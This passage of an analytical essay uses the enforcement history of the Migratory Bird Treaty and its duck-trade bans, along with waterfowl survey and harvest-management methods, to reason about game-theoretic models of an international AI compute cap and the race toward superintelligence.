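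Secrecy also undermines one of Barrett's more encouraging results. He finds that a treaty able to deter countries from withdrawing can also deter members from cheating without further measures, because the worst a cheater can do is what it would have done outside the treaty. This depends on the other members noticing the cheating and responding. A country that secretly broke a compute cap would do better than one that openly withdrew, because its rivals would keep observing the cap.

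### If the winner would lose too

In the analysis so far, a country that breaches alone comes out ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute this for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which other writers call an assurance game or a stag hunt. In such a game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

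The LessWrong post gives a simple version. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the builder loses control, both sides lose a much larger amount, D. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose W is 1 and D is 9, so losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Build alone (T) | Neither builds (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Confidence in the other side needed to hold back |
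|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No amount is enough |
| 11% | −0.10 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.88 | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |

The game changes when T falls below R, which happens when the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent in this example. It would be 50 percent if losing control were as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it were 99 times as bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that an agreement is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, above these thresholds, and that verification and assurance are the hard part.

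The last column follows from the same payoffs and shows how hard that part could be. In an assurance game, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race in which each side runs because it expects the other to. If the chance of losing control were 11 percent, a government would need to be 90 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Inspections would matter nearly as much as in the prisoner's dilemma, but mainly to reassure each side that the other was holding back.

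This version resembles the bird case more closely, because a breach also harms the party that commits it. In the duck example, the overhunting country bears half the damage, which isn't quite enough to stop it from overhunting. A developer that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else. If governments believed such a loss of control was likely, they would have a stronger reason to keep the agreement than the bird treaty's parties had.

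### The beliefs that decide between the models

Abraham and colleagues reach the same division with a different model, in which two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. Let A and B be the values of finishing first and second, x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and c the shared harm from a risky AGI. A country gains by accelerating, even against a careful rival, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second and x is one quarter, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared harm is below 25, and careful development by both sides is stable when it is above 25. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

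The disagreement is therefore mostly about the inputs. Someone who thinks developers will very probably keep control, or that losing it would do serious but limited damage, should expect a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 15 percent should expect an assurance game if losing control is at least six times as bad as winning is good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 percent in its model, drawing on surveys of AI researchers. Such surveys are weak evidence about a technology nobody has built, but government officials have little better.

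Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, as the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" implied. In the LessWrong post's model, fear of falling behind cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no fear of losing to it. But the fear does raise the amount of trust required. For an official who thought losing to the rival was as bad as losing control, the required trust would rise from the 44 percent in the table to 80 percent.

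The two sides also need to hold similar beliefs, and to know that they do. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Rendall and colleagues expect disagreement about what is safe, so the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If nineteen developers put the chance of losing control at 20 percent and the twentieth puts it at 5 percent, the payoffs in the table give the twentieth a reason to go ahead alone. But Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing at all, and talk of a race could push it into one.

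Two of these models also leave out the outcome a compute cap is meant to produce, which is that rivals stop development. In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game, one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, a state that pauses can still win the race, and would do so safely, so pausing there means developing slowly and carefully. Both papers are therefore more informative about whether rivals might agree to go slowly than about whether they would agree to stop.

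### Many countries and unequal ones

The bird treaty needed only two parties, the smallest possible number. In an example from FAO's study, based on Barrett's models, ten identical countries decide whether to sign a pollution treaty. Their combined benefit is 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. Only three countries stay in the treaty, for a total of 57,200, because a fourth would get 5,600 as a member and 6,200 by leaving the work to the other three. Barrett finds more generally that full cooperation among all the world's countries is sustainable only when there is little to gain from it. When a treaty has many members, they all give up the benefits of cooperation if they punish one cheater, so they may prefer to overlook the offence.

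A compute cap could start with two countries, but others would soon have to join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Unlike the countries in FAO's pollution example, members could refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would hurt the outsiders without requiring members to abandon the cap.

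Having many firms is less of a problem for the treaty itself, as long as governments can control them. Abraham and colleagues assume that they can. Roussel and colleagues are more doubtful and note that parties competing for office may make choices that harm the country in the long run. A government that depends on its AI companies for growth or campaign money may be reluctant to enforce a cap even if it would gain from one.

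Unequal capacity is harder to deal with. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, two equally capable states face an assurance game when the stakes are winner-takes-all, there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and a loss of control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Under the same conditions, a state far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy does best to pause whatever the other does, while the weaker state does best to race. They call this "subversion". The weaker state has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, so a promise of restraint from the leader doesn't stop it from racing.

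Compensating the weaker state might persuade it to comply. In the fur seal treaty of 1911, the United States and Russia gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins in return for ending their hunt at sea. In the repeated game with a temptation of 20, a yearly payment of 5 for compliance would raise the weaker state's reward from 3 to 8 and lower the weight it must place on the future to keep complying from 0.89 to 0.63. An AI agreement could offer money, or access to models and computing power for permitted uses. This compensation would have to stop promptly after a breach, and it would be much less effective if the breach had already brought a permanent lead.

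## How the sale of wild birds was stopped: court, trade and warden records

Fines under the 1918 Act were often too small and too unlikely to outweigh the profit from illegal birds. In the Act's first twenty years, the federal government had between 24 and 60 officers to enforce it across the country. In the two years with full totals, fines and costs came to about $22 per conviction. The open trade in wild ducks still ended, but an illegal trade took over part of the business and lasted for at least forty years. The end of the open trade and the survival of the illegal one both depended on how ducks got from hunters to diners.

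### The trade before 1918

Before the Civil War most market hunters sold their birds close to home, and Petrie, in *Ducks for Sale*, thinks they probably had little effect on the continent's ducks. But by the late 1800s hunters could sell to distant cities, because railways reached remote marshes and ice from ice plants kept the birds from spoiling on the way.

The best-known weapon of the trade was the punt gun, a muzzle-loader about ten feet long that a hunter laid along the bow of a small boat. The largest fired two pounds of shot, as much as 25 ordinary shotgun shells. The hunter lay flat, paddled by hand into a resting flock at night and fired, often only once before going home. Petrie estimates that a good shot killed 40 or 50 birds. Hunters could kill more birds with repeating shotguns, which appeared in the 1880s, because they could use them by day and on any marsh. Atley Lankford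 of Maryland killed 35,000 ducks with a semi-automatic between 1910 and 1918. Other men used chicken-wire traps baited with corn, and one man tending a dozen traps could catch 40 to 50 ducks a night.

At Heron Lake in southern Minnesota, seven hunters shot about 14,000 ducks and shorebirds in a single season, according to the Star Tribune's *Centennial observance of Migratory Bird Treaty brings back memories of gritty Minnesota* (2016). Dealers kept the birds in icehouses until they had enough to sell, and a dozen teal fetched $2 to $2.50. Mallards fetched more, at $1.25 a pair, according to the Illinois State Museum's *Three Hunters Bag 192 Ducks in Eight Days*, which also cites a report that three men took 3,008 ducks in eight days near Bath, Illinois, in 1901. If the ducks were all mallards, each man would have made about $78 a day.

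The biggest totals are much less reliable. Petrie repeats reports of 1,000 ducks a day leaving Reelfoot Lake in Tennessee and of 3 million killed in one year in Louisiana. But biologists did not begin estimating duck populations until 1955, so it is hard to say what share of the birds the trade was taking.

By the 1890s, game merchants and shipping companies were hiring "commission hunters", who followed the migration for a percentage of the proceeds. The companies supplied the guns, some of which held 11 shells, and shipped ammunition ahead. The canvasback was the most valuable duck because its diet of wild celery gave it a flavour diners prized. A prime pair could sell for the equivalent of $100 today, and the best birds went to restaurants in New York, Baltimore and Chicago. One Chicago hotelier's Thanksgiving menu for 1886 offered roast canvasback and broiled teal. No matter how many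 men hunted the marshes, most of the valuable birds passed through a limited number of dealers, rail depots and expensive dining rooms.

A different group of hunters shot egrets and other birds to supply hat makers with plumes. In Florida, where some of the worst killing occurred, Audubon societies hired their own wardens to guard nesting colonies. A plume hunter murdered one of the wardens, Guy Bradley, in 1905. Ornithologists and the Audubon societies also persuaded 11 state legislatures to pass a model bird-protection law (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2022).

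### Why state laws and the Lacey Act left it alive

Minnesota banned spring hunting and the sale of game in 1901, and in 1903 it set its first daily limit, 100 birds. Market hunting continued at Heron Lake. In 1905 informants led police to a large load of ducks on its way to Chicago, and the prosecution of the two men involved had mixed results.

George Lawyer, the chief US game warden when the 1918 Act took effect, described in *Federal Protection of Migratory Birds* (1919) how hunters evaded such bans. Most states had prohibited the sale of game for at least part of the year, but a hunter could secretly ship his ducks to a nearby state where the market was still open, and in a lawful shop there they looked like any others.

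State hunting seasons had a similar weakness. The number of states that banned all spring shooting rose from nine in 1900 to 31 by 1918, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture. Thirteen states still allowed hunting for five to seven and a half months of the year. Lawyer added the state seasons together and found that hunters could legally shoot migratory birds somewhere along the birds' route in every month.

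The Lacey Act of 1900 was supposed to stop the shipments. Its agents watched rail terminals and ports for game killed illegally in one state and sent to another. An agent who opened a barrel of ducks had to link it to a violation in the state it came from. The government also employed too few agents to search much of the traffic. DelHomme, in *The Punt Gun and the Race to Save America's Wildlife*, blames the continued trade on this shortage and the size of the profits. With the Act in force, one Louisiana hunter, Theodore Johnson, sold about 10,000 birds every season from 1902 to 1911.

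### Wardens, cases and fines after 1918

The first regulations under the 1918 Act took effect on July 31, 1918. They banned the sale of wild migratory birds for food throughout the United States, so there was no longer an open market across the state line. They also banned guns larger than 10-gauge, which ruled out the punt gun. The Convention required labels on packages crossing the international border, and the regulations applied a similar requirement to every shipment of migratory game birds, even within a state. One person could send at most two days' bag out of a state in a week.

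The regulations also set the first national bag limits. Some states already had stricter ones. Illinois had cut its limit from 50 ducks a day in 1903 to 20 by 1907, and Minnesota's reached 15 in 1919. Time's *Animals Game Gossip*, from about 1929, mentions states where a hunter could still kill 25 birds a day. States could tighten the federal limit but not relax it, so the national figure must have been at least 25. Federal officials cut the limits on ducks and geese starting in the autumn of 1930.

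According to the Fish and Wildlife Service, only 24 federal game wardens enforced these rules in the 1920s, and 28 in 1934. Their work produced a steady flow of small cases. *Courts Impose Heavy Fines for Illegal Duck Hunting* (U.S. Department of Agriculture, 1923) summarizes about 100 cases that ended in January 1923. It lists ten fines of $100, and most of the others were between $1 and $25. A hunter shooting at the pace of the three men near Bath would have earned back a $100 fine in less than two days, even at 1901 prices.

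The Bureau of Biological Survey, the U.S. Agriculture Department agency that ran the wardens, published fuller totals for some years. The table draws on the department's *Redington Makes Report on Wild-Life Administration* (1931) and the bureau's annual report (1938). The number of officers for 1931 comes from the department's *Redington Reports Progress in Protection of Wild Life* (1930).

| | Year to June 1931 | Year to June 1938 |
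|---|---|---|
| Federal officers | 25 | 41, plus 19 deputies for about six months each |
| Cases closed under the 1918 Act | 406 | 730 |
| Convictions | 267 | 576 |
| Fines and costs | $5,965 | $12,456 |
| Fines and costs per conviction | $22 | $22 |
| Convictions per full-time officer | 11 | 11 |

Convictions more than doubled between the two years, but so did the number of officers, counting each deputy as half, so convictions per officer barely changed. Two years is limited evidence, but it suggests that the totals mostly reflect how many cases officers could handle, rather than how many people were breaking the law. Illegal kills that nobody saw were not recorded, and a fall in convictions could mean less poaching or fewer patrols.

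The conviction rate is no better a guide. In 1938 it was 79 percent of the cases closed. *Wildlife Protection* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the rate averaged above 90 percent for wildlife cases of all kinds that the Fish and Wildlife Service prepared for prosecution. Agents choose which cases to prepare, so a high rate shows that they chose well but doesn't measure how many offenders they missed.

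Official assessments of compliance also became much more pessimistic during the 1920s. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (1921) reported fewer spring violations and convictions in nearly every case. By 1930 Paul Redington, the head of the Biological Survey, was complaining of "increasing disregard" for the rules each season. He blamed the general knowledge that the federal government was not equipped to enforce them, and said poachers' use of cars, motorboats and aeroplanes had made the work of his 25 officers much harder. In the same report he asked for a force three times as large, so he had a reason to overstate the problem, but the cases of the following decade largely support him.

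Courts sometimes imposed severe penalties. One man paid a record fine of $2,700 for killing 90 eider ducks, or $30 a bird. In 1938 more than thirty offenders went to jail, including one who received an 18-month sentence.

State wardens did much of the enforcement. In the year to June 1938, federal agents supplied information for 1,637 cases in the courts of 40 states, involving other game as well as migratory birds. Fines in those cases came to $45,972, nearly four times the federal total. State and local police also helped. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (1932) describes Illinois highway police joining state and federal wardens to arrest three men travelling with illegal birds in two cars.

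This cooperation took time to develop. The federal warden whom Missouri sued in *Missouri v. Holland* had arrested the state's own attorney general for breaking the hunting rules. Georgia's officials were more practical. In the *Ninth annual report of the Department of Game and Fish of Georgia* (1920), they warned that a state licence would not protect a hunter from a federal fine, and asked for power to match the state's seasons to the federal ones, which had changed three times in eighteen months. The two dozen federal officers would have had little help enforcing the federal rules without state laws that conformed to them, and by 1931, 45 of the 48 states had passed such laws.

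Canada also had to establish its own authority. The Supreme Court of Prince Edward Island upheld the Canadian act in *The King v. Clark* (1920), which the Bureau of Biological Survey noted in a 1924 compilation of bird laws. Canadian authorities were already prosecuting offenders by September 1920, the date of a short notice by the ornithologist Percy Taverner, *Prosecutions, Migratory Birds Convention Act and Northwest Game Act*.

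### The ducks that kept reaching restaurants

Petrie writes that the 1918 Act drove up the price of ducks and that hard times kept men in the business. In Chicago during Prohibition, smugglers known as "duckleggers" supplied ducks to expensive restaurants. In 1929 a federal officer named John Perry disguised himself as a tramp called "Dopey" to infiltrate the city's poachers. This was his agency's first undercover operation.

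A warden's work could be dangerous. Poachers in Iowa shot dead Edgar Lindgren, a federal warden, in 1922. Ken Roahen, whose first post was in Peoria, Illinois, went to hospital six times in his first five years after beatings and shootings. He later wrote that the duck rings had offered him bribes totalling several thousand dollars and tried to dynamite the boats he slept on. People who hunt only to feed their families don't go to such lengths, so the violence is some evidence that the trade still made a lot of money.

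The illegal trade on the Chesapeake marshes relied on traps, which are quiet. Agents destroyed nearly 500 of them in three months, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Federal Agents Destroy Nearly 500 Duck Traps in Maryland, Virginia* (1938). At the rate Petrie gives for a dozen traps, 500 working traps would have caught about 1,900 ducks a night. Dealers sold most of the catch in large eastern cities.

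By the late 1930s the Survey had shifted from pursuing individual hunters to pursuing whole supply networks. Around Memphis, agents spent more than 18 months undercover, arrested 52 people and collected over 3,000 illegal birds. In Texas they found a night club owner who had bought thousands of waterfowl and other game. He received an 18-month sentence, and a state court fined 28 of the people who had bought from him.

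The next campaign, on the Eastern Shore of Maryland and Virginia, produced evidence against both sellers and buyers. "We have to get the buyer as well as the seller", the chief of the federal agents said in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *U.S. Opens Drive on Duck Bootleggers and Buyers* (1939). The area had been supplying restaurants, night spots and private clubs from Norfolk to Boston. By June 1939, the courts had convicted 42 people, and 20 more were awaiting trial.

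The Bureau of Biological Survey (1940) reported that in California about twenty owners and employees of hotels, restaurants and poultry companies paid fines totaling $2,190, and four market hunters went to jail for 30 to 90 days. A few months later, *17 Market Hunters and Wildfowl Bootleggers Convicted as Survey Ends West Coast* (Bureau of Biological Survey, 1940) described a ring that supplied San Francisco and Sacramento. Fifteen of the 17 people convicted received jail terms totaling 44 months.

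Ducks were on sale in California again by the 1950s. The federal investigator Tony Stefano gathered the evidence for 28 convictions there in 1954. He then exposed 56 people in Texas who, by one estimate, killed and sold 150,000 to 200,000 ducks and geese a year.

His last target was the Midwest. According to Outdoor Life's *The Ducklegger War* (1958), he moved his family to East Peoria under a false name and took a job as a travelling louvre salesman. He first told hunters that he needed ducks to please his customers, and later that an uncle in Chicago would take all he could get. Between October 1956 and the spring of 1958 he bought 5,141 ducks. Other agents collected them at night, tagged them and froze them as evidence. In September 1958 more than 80 officers set out at dawn with 95 warrants.

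Stefano's account suggests how much ordinary patrols missed. Local officers knew that people were shooting ducks for market, and often knew who they were, but made only occasional arrests. When a squad of federal agents drove into the area one evening, a leading market hunter told Stefano about it before midnight. Stefano believed he had bought less than 5 percent of the ducks sold in the places where he worked. If he was right, more than 100,000 ducks were sold there over those two seasons. Fish and Wildlife officials thought the wider ring might have been selling 250,000 a year. Both figures are guesses by people with an interest in a big case, but the 5,141 frozen ducks are strong evidence of a large trade.

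Even 250,000 ducks a year from about half a dozen states is only a twelfth of what hunters reportedly killed in Louisiana alone in one year of the legal trade. The law had greatly reduced commercial hunting without ending it. That was tolerable for ducks, and an investigation could take two years without much harm to the species. A large training run can finish in a few months, so a two-year investigation would end after the model had been trained.

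### Whether banning sale did more than limiting seasons

In his 1931 report, Redington called the ban on sale the most effective federal action to maintain waterfowl, because it removed the commercial incentive to kill them. He was judging his own agency's work, but there is a good case for his view.

The trade in wild ducks was most vulnerable at the point of sale. To enforce a season or a bag limit, a warden has to be on the right marsh at the right time. In 1938 the Survey estimated that there were 1.5 million potential waterfowl hunters, or more than 36,000 for each of its 41 permanent agents. But a commercial seller needs a buyer, the buyer needs customers, and any of them might be an agent. Stefano began his Midwest investigation by asking a used-car dealer about ducks, and the dealer shouted to the men on the lot to see who had some for sale.

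The ban probably achieved most of its effect without any action by officers. A hotel that printed canvasback on its menu after 1918 was giving public evidence of a federal offence, and a railway company had little reason to risk prosecution over a few barrels of birds. Hotels and railways had made the trade national, and they had other business to lose. The trade that survived relied on night clubs, taverns and private buyers, and on cars to move the birds.

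A ban on all sales also meant that wardens did not have to tell legal ducks from illegal ones. If the law had still allowed the sale of ducks shot in season, a dealer with 10,000 birds in cold storage could have said that they came from 400 hunters who had each killed 25 in a day, and no warden could have checked.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that a close season seems to have done a lot of good before any national ban on sale. The Weeks-McLean Act of 1913 did not prohibit sale, but it let federal officials set close seasons, which they used to stop spring shooting. Lawyer estimated that 95 percent of sportsmen obeyed. He reported that after five years almost all game commissioners and leading sportsmen agreed that waterfowl were more plentiful than at any time in the previous 25 years, and credited the end of spring shooting. These were the impressions of the law's supporters,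 and many states restricted sale by then. Still, Lawyer had no motive to overstate what the 1913 act achieved, since he was arguing that the 1918 Act was better.

Strict limits would also have hurt market hunters if they had obeyed them. A man who shot 25 ducks every day of a three-and-a-half-month season would have killed about 2,650, roughly a quarter of what Johnson used to sell in Louisiana. But the limits were hard to enforce, and the ban on sale helped with that.

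The ban on sale also did nothing to limit hunters who ate what they shot. If 1.5 million hunters each killed two more ducks a year, they would kill another 3 million, as many as the reported total for Louisiana at its worst. Redington wrote in the same 1931 report that growing numbers of better-equipped hunters made limits on the kill necessary to save some species from extinction. His agency had just cut the season to one month. The ban on sale probably did more than seasons and bag limits to end killing on an industrial scale, but less to restrain everyone else. We cannot separate the two effects more precisely from court records, because the national ban and the national bag limits began together.

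The exception for ducks raised on farms is closer to what a compute cap would need. AI chips would remain legal to buy and sell under a cap, so having a shipment of them would not prove a violation. Regulators would need to know which chips were declared, much as bird officials relied on permits, marked packages and breeders' reports to distinguish farmed ducks from wild ones. The farms were small, and permit holders raised 73,933 birds in 1930, almost all of them mallards. Farmed ducks did not satisfy the demand for wild ones. Night clubs in the 1950s wanted proof that their ducks were wild, so trappers put live birds in a sack and shot them to leave lead in the meat.

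The duck trade also depended on repeated sales, and each one gave investigators another chance to detect it. A company that had already bought its chips could use them for years without dealing with a seller. A control on chip sales would therefore be much less effective against hidden computing capacity acquired before the control began.

### Spring hunting in the North

The ban on sale did not affect people who hunted only to feed themselves. Many of them lived in northern Canada and Alaska, where the Convention's general close season, from March 10 to September 1, covered the months when ducks and geese came north to nest. The Convention let Indigenous people take auks, puffins and some similar seabirds at any time of year, and it let "Indians" take scoters, a kind of sea duck, for food. It made no such exception for geese or other ducks, so a family that shot a goose for food in May was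 breaking the law.

There were no dealers to prosecute or shipments to search, and the hunters were spread over an enormous area. A rule written around sport and commerce further south had little chance of working there, and spring hunting continued. In the 1995 *Protocol* that finally changed the rule, the United States and Canada recognized "customary and traditional taking" in Alaska and stated that they did not intend to cause a significant increase in the number of birds killed. The two governments came close to admitting that the rule had not stopped spring hunting, because legalizing it could leave the total roughly unchanged only if people were already hunting in spring.

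The governments' stated reasons were partly legal. Canada's constitution protects the existing rights of Aboriginal peoples, and the governments said in the Protocol's preamble that the Convention had to change to conform with those rights. Aboriginal people in Canada who hold such rights may now take migratory birds and their eggs all year. In some northern areas, other qualified residents may also hunt for food all year where agreements with Aboriginal peoples allow it. In Alaska, Indigenous inhabitants may take birds and eggs in seasons that fit their traditional uses, and they help write the rules as members of the bodies that manage the hunt.

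Nearly eighty years after the 1916 treaty, the Protocol relaxed the close season where it could not be enforced, but it is much stricter about trade. Aboriginal people in Canada may sell down and other inedible products, but they may trade the birds and eggs only within or between their own communities, as their agreements provide. Other northern residents who hunt for food under the new rules may not sell their birds at all. The governments also added to the treaty a general ban on selling migratory birds, their nests and their eggs, which until then had existed only in national law.

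## Bird surveys and harvest counts: how limits were set and which species recovered

The two governments ran the Convention for almost forty years without a regular count of the continent's breeding ducks. Officials set seasons and bag limits from the reports of wardens, hunters and local observers. They could see that ducks were scarce in the early 1930s, but not how far numbers had fallen. Regular counts began in the 1950s. They are good evidence of how hunting limits work today, but much weaker evidence of what the treaty did for birds in its first decades, when the legal market had just closed.

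### Counting ducks from the air

The main survey dates from 1955. Each spring, crews from American and Canadian agencies fly along fixed lines over Alaska, western and central Canada and the north-central United States, counting ducks and the ponds where they breed. *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) puts this area at 1.3 million square miles. A newer survey, with estimates going back to the 1990s, covers eastern Canada and Maine.

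Aircrews miss many ducks, so on the prairies ground teams recount some stretches of the route. If an aircrew counted 50 mallards on a stretch where the ground team found 100, biologists would double the aerial count of mallards, then scale up from the strips flown to the whole region.

The 2026 estimate was 33.4 million ducks, 6 percent below the average since 1955. The standard error was 0.6 million, so sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of two million from one year to the next. The total excludes sea ducks, mergansers and wood ducks because many of them breed outside the survey area. Biologists track wood ducks with the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which observers count birds along set roadside routes in May and June.

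The counts depend on staff and money. No crews flew the main survey in 2020 or 2021, because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service dropped three eastern regions in 2011 because it had fewer aircrew, and another in 2017 because wind turbines and power lines made flying there more dangerous. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024), representatives of the Atlantic states complained of "continued erosion of funding" for monitoring. They wrote that the agency was changing its surveys because it could not afford them, rather than to make them more efficient.

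### Counting what hunters kill

Every year since 1952, the agency has asked a sample of hunters how many birds they shot. It first drew the sample from buyers of the duck stamp, a federal permit that waterfowl hunters have had to buy since 1934, and now draws it from state lists of registered hunters. Since 1961 it has also asked some hunters to mail in a wing from every duck they shoot. Biologists can usually tell the duck's species, age and sex from the wing, and a high proportion of young birds indicates a good breeding season.

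*Migratory Bird Hunting Activity and Harvest during the 2025–2026 Hunting Season* (Raftovich, Walter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1.2 million hunters killed 15 million ducks that season. Only 15 percent of the hunters surveyed replied. People who shot nothing are less likely to answer, which inflates the estimates, especially for birds that few people hunt. The estimated kill of rails rose by 247 percent in one year and that of gallinules by 310 percent. Raftovich and colleagues think that missing replies explain most such large increases.

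The wing collection also fell short. Hunters sent in 49,492 wings and other parts, the fewest in the survey's history and 41 percent of the target. The agency had received its new envelopes late, and a government shutdown stopped staff from sending more.

Banding lets biologists estimate the kill without relying on what hunters remember. Before the season, crews trap ducks and put a numbered metal band on one of each duck's legs. Suppose they band 1,000 ducks and hunters report shooting 80 of them. If hunters report 80 percent of the bands they find, they must have shot about 100 of the banded ducks (80 ÷ 0.8), or 10 percent. Biologists call this percentage the harvest rate.

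The estimate depends on the reporting rate. If hunters reported only 40 percent of bands, the same 80 reports would mean they had shot 200 ducks, or 20 percent. To measure the reporting rate, biologists put bands that promise a cash reward on some ducks and compare how often hunters report reward bands and ordinary bands. Chance also affects the estimate. With 1,000 banded ducks and a known reporting rate of 80 percent, the margin of error on the 10 percent estimate is about two percentage points either way.

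Banding can also produce a population estimate. If hunters kill 500,000 adult geese and bands show that this was 5 percent of the adults, there were about 10 million adults. Frederick Lincoln, who ran the Biological Survey's banding work, published this method in 1930. Biologists now use it for snow geese, many of which nest in parts of the Arctic that are difficult to survey. But an error in either the estimated kill or the harvest rate makes the population estimate wrong too. Dooley and colleagues report that the estimated number of adult Ross's geese, a smaller relative of the snow goose, fell 61 percent between 2023 and 2024. Only an extraordinary die-off could kill that many adults in a year, so some of the fall probably comes from the method.

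### How a count becomes a hunting season

To set the length of the duck hunting season, officials need to know both how many ducks there are and how a longer season would affect the number the following spring. Biologists have argued about that effect for decades.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 ducks alive in September would die before spring if nobody hunted, and that hunters shoot 10. If hunting deaths add to the others, which is called additive mortality, 40 percent of the remaining 90 die as well and 54 ducks return to breed. If the remaining ducks have more food and less disease, fewer of them die over the winter and as many as 60 may return, which is called compensatory mortality. Biologists disagree about which happens, and also about breeding. When ducks are scarce, each pair may raise many more young because it has less competition, or only a few more.

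In 1995 the agency adopted adaptive harvest management, a method for setting seasons while these arguments were still unsettled. Combining the two views of mortality with the two views of breeding gave four rival models of the mallard population. Biologists gave each model a weight, the probability that it was the right one. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* describes the yearly cycle that follows.

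First, officials define a few season packages, each with a season length and a bag limit. A computer program then works out which package should give hunters the most ducks over the long run, given the number of ducks and ponds and the weight of each model. It also allows for unpredictable weather, errors in the counts and the fact that the rules only loosely control how many birds hunters shoot. After officials choose a package, each model forecasts the number of mallards the next spring. After the next survey, the models that forecast better gain weight and the others lose it.

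Suppose two models with equal weight forecast 7 million and 8 million mallards, and forecasts are typically off by half a million. If the survey finds 7.2 million, that count is about 3.3 times as likely under the first model, so the first model's weight rises from 50 to 77 percent. A second year with the same errors would raise it to 92 percent. This works only because a count can show that a forecast was wrong, and nobody yet has a comparable count for the risks of AI.

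The table shows the packages for the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four north–south migration routes that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service uses as management regions. The figures come from the agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024).

| Package | Season | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected kill of adult male mallards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% |
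| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% |

Even a closed American season would not bring the kill to zero, because Canadians would still be hunting. Compared with adult males, hunters shoot young males at nearly twice the rate and adult females at about half the rate. The liberal season in the Pacific Flyway lasts 107 days, about the three and a half months the Convention allows.

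Shortening a hunting season reduces the kill less than proportionally. Cutting the season from 60 days to 45, a 25 percent reduction, lowers the expected kill by only 15 percent. In California and Oregon, biologists found no clear relationship between changes in the rules and the share of mallards that hunters shot, but they had changed how they estimated that share between the two periods they compared.

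For the 2025 season, the agency published a table of recommended packages for every combination of mallard and pond numbers. With 5 million ponds and a liberal season the year before, the recommendation was a closed season at 4 million mallards, a restrictive one at 4.5 million, a moderate one at 5 million and a liberal one from 5.25 million upwards. The 2024 surveys had found 6.6 million mallards and 5.2 million ponds, so the recommended season was liberal.

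The objective is to maximize the number of ducks hunters can shoot over the long run, which is different from having as many ducks as possible. The agency's model for mallards in Alaska shows the difference. Leaving aside an adjustment for the effect of hunting on survival, the population's yearly growth is

growth = r × N × (1 − N/K),

where N is the number of mallards, r is their growth rate when they have plenty of room, and K is the number the habitat can support. The agency's estimates are 0.31 for r and 950,000 for K. A population of 800,000 would grow by about 39,000 a year, while one of 475,000 would grow by about 74,000. Hunters can therefore take the most birds each year from a population at about half its natural size.

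### What thirty years of forecasts have taught

The weights were supposed to show which model was right, but in 2024, almost thirty years after the method began, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still cited the debate over whether hunting deaths add to other deaths as an example of what biologists do not fully understand.

One reason is that officials have hardly varied the seasons. All the measured harvest rates for mid-continent mallards, the main population, come from liberal seasons between 1998 and 2023. The agency has no measurements from the current moderate and restrictive packages, so it estimates their effects by scaling down from the liberal one. Biologists would need to compare different seasons to learn their effects, but hunters would not welcome a short season for that purpose when ducks are plentiful.

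The cycle exposed errors in the models. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service corrected models that had overestimated the growth rates of mid-continent mallards by 11 percent and eastern mallards by 16 percent. Those are large errors in a system used to decide whether hunters should take 9 or 11 percent of the adult males. For mid-continent mallards, the agency has since replaced the rival models with a single model that combines count, banding and harvest data to estimate how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly crowding affects breeding.

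The regional counts that Dooley and colleagues report for 2026 add up to about 6.0 million mid-continent mallards, below the range of 6.2 to 11.9 million recorded between 1992 and 2024. That total would still have called for a liberal season under the 2025 table. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group that many hunters support, expects the agency to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways again for 2027–28.

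The recommendations also lag behind the surveys. Officials used to set each autumn's season after that spring's survey. They now decide a year ahead, so the spring 2026 count will guide the autumn 2027 season. Biologists from the Mississippi Flyway worried about this delay after the 2021 drought, according to the Harvest Management Working Group. A liberal season was planned for 2022–23, and the agency indicated it would consider changing the plan only to close the season completely, not to shorten it.

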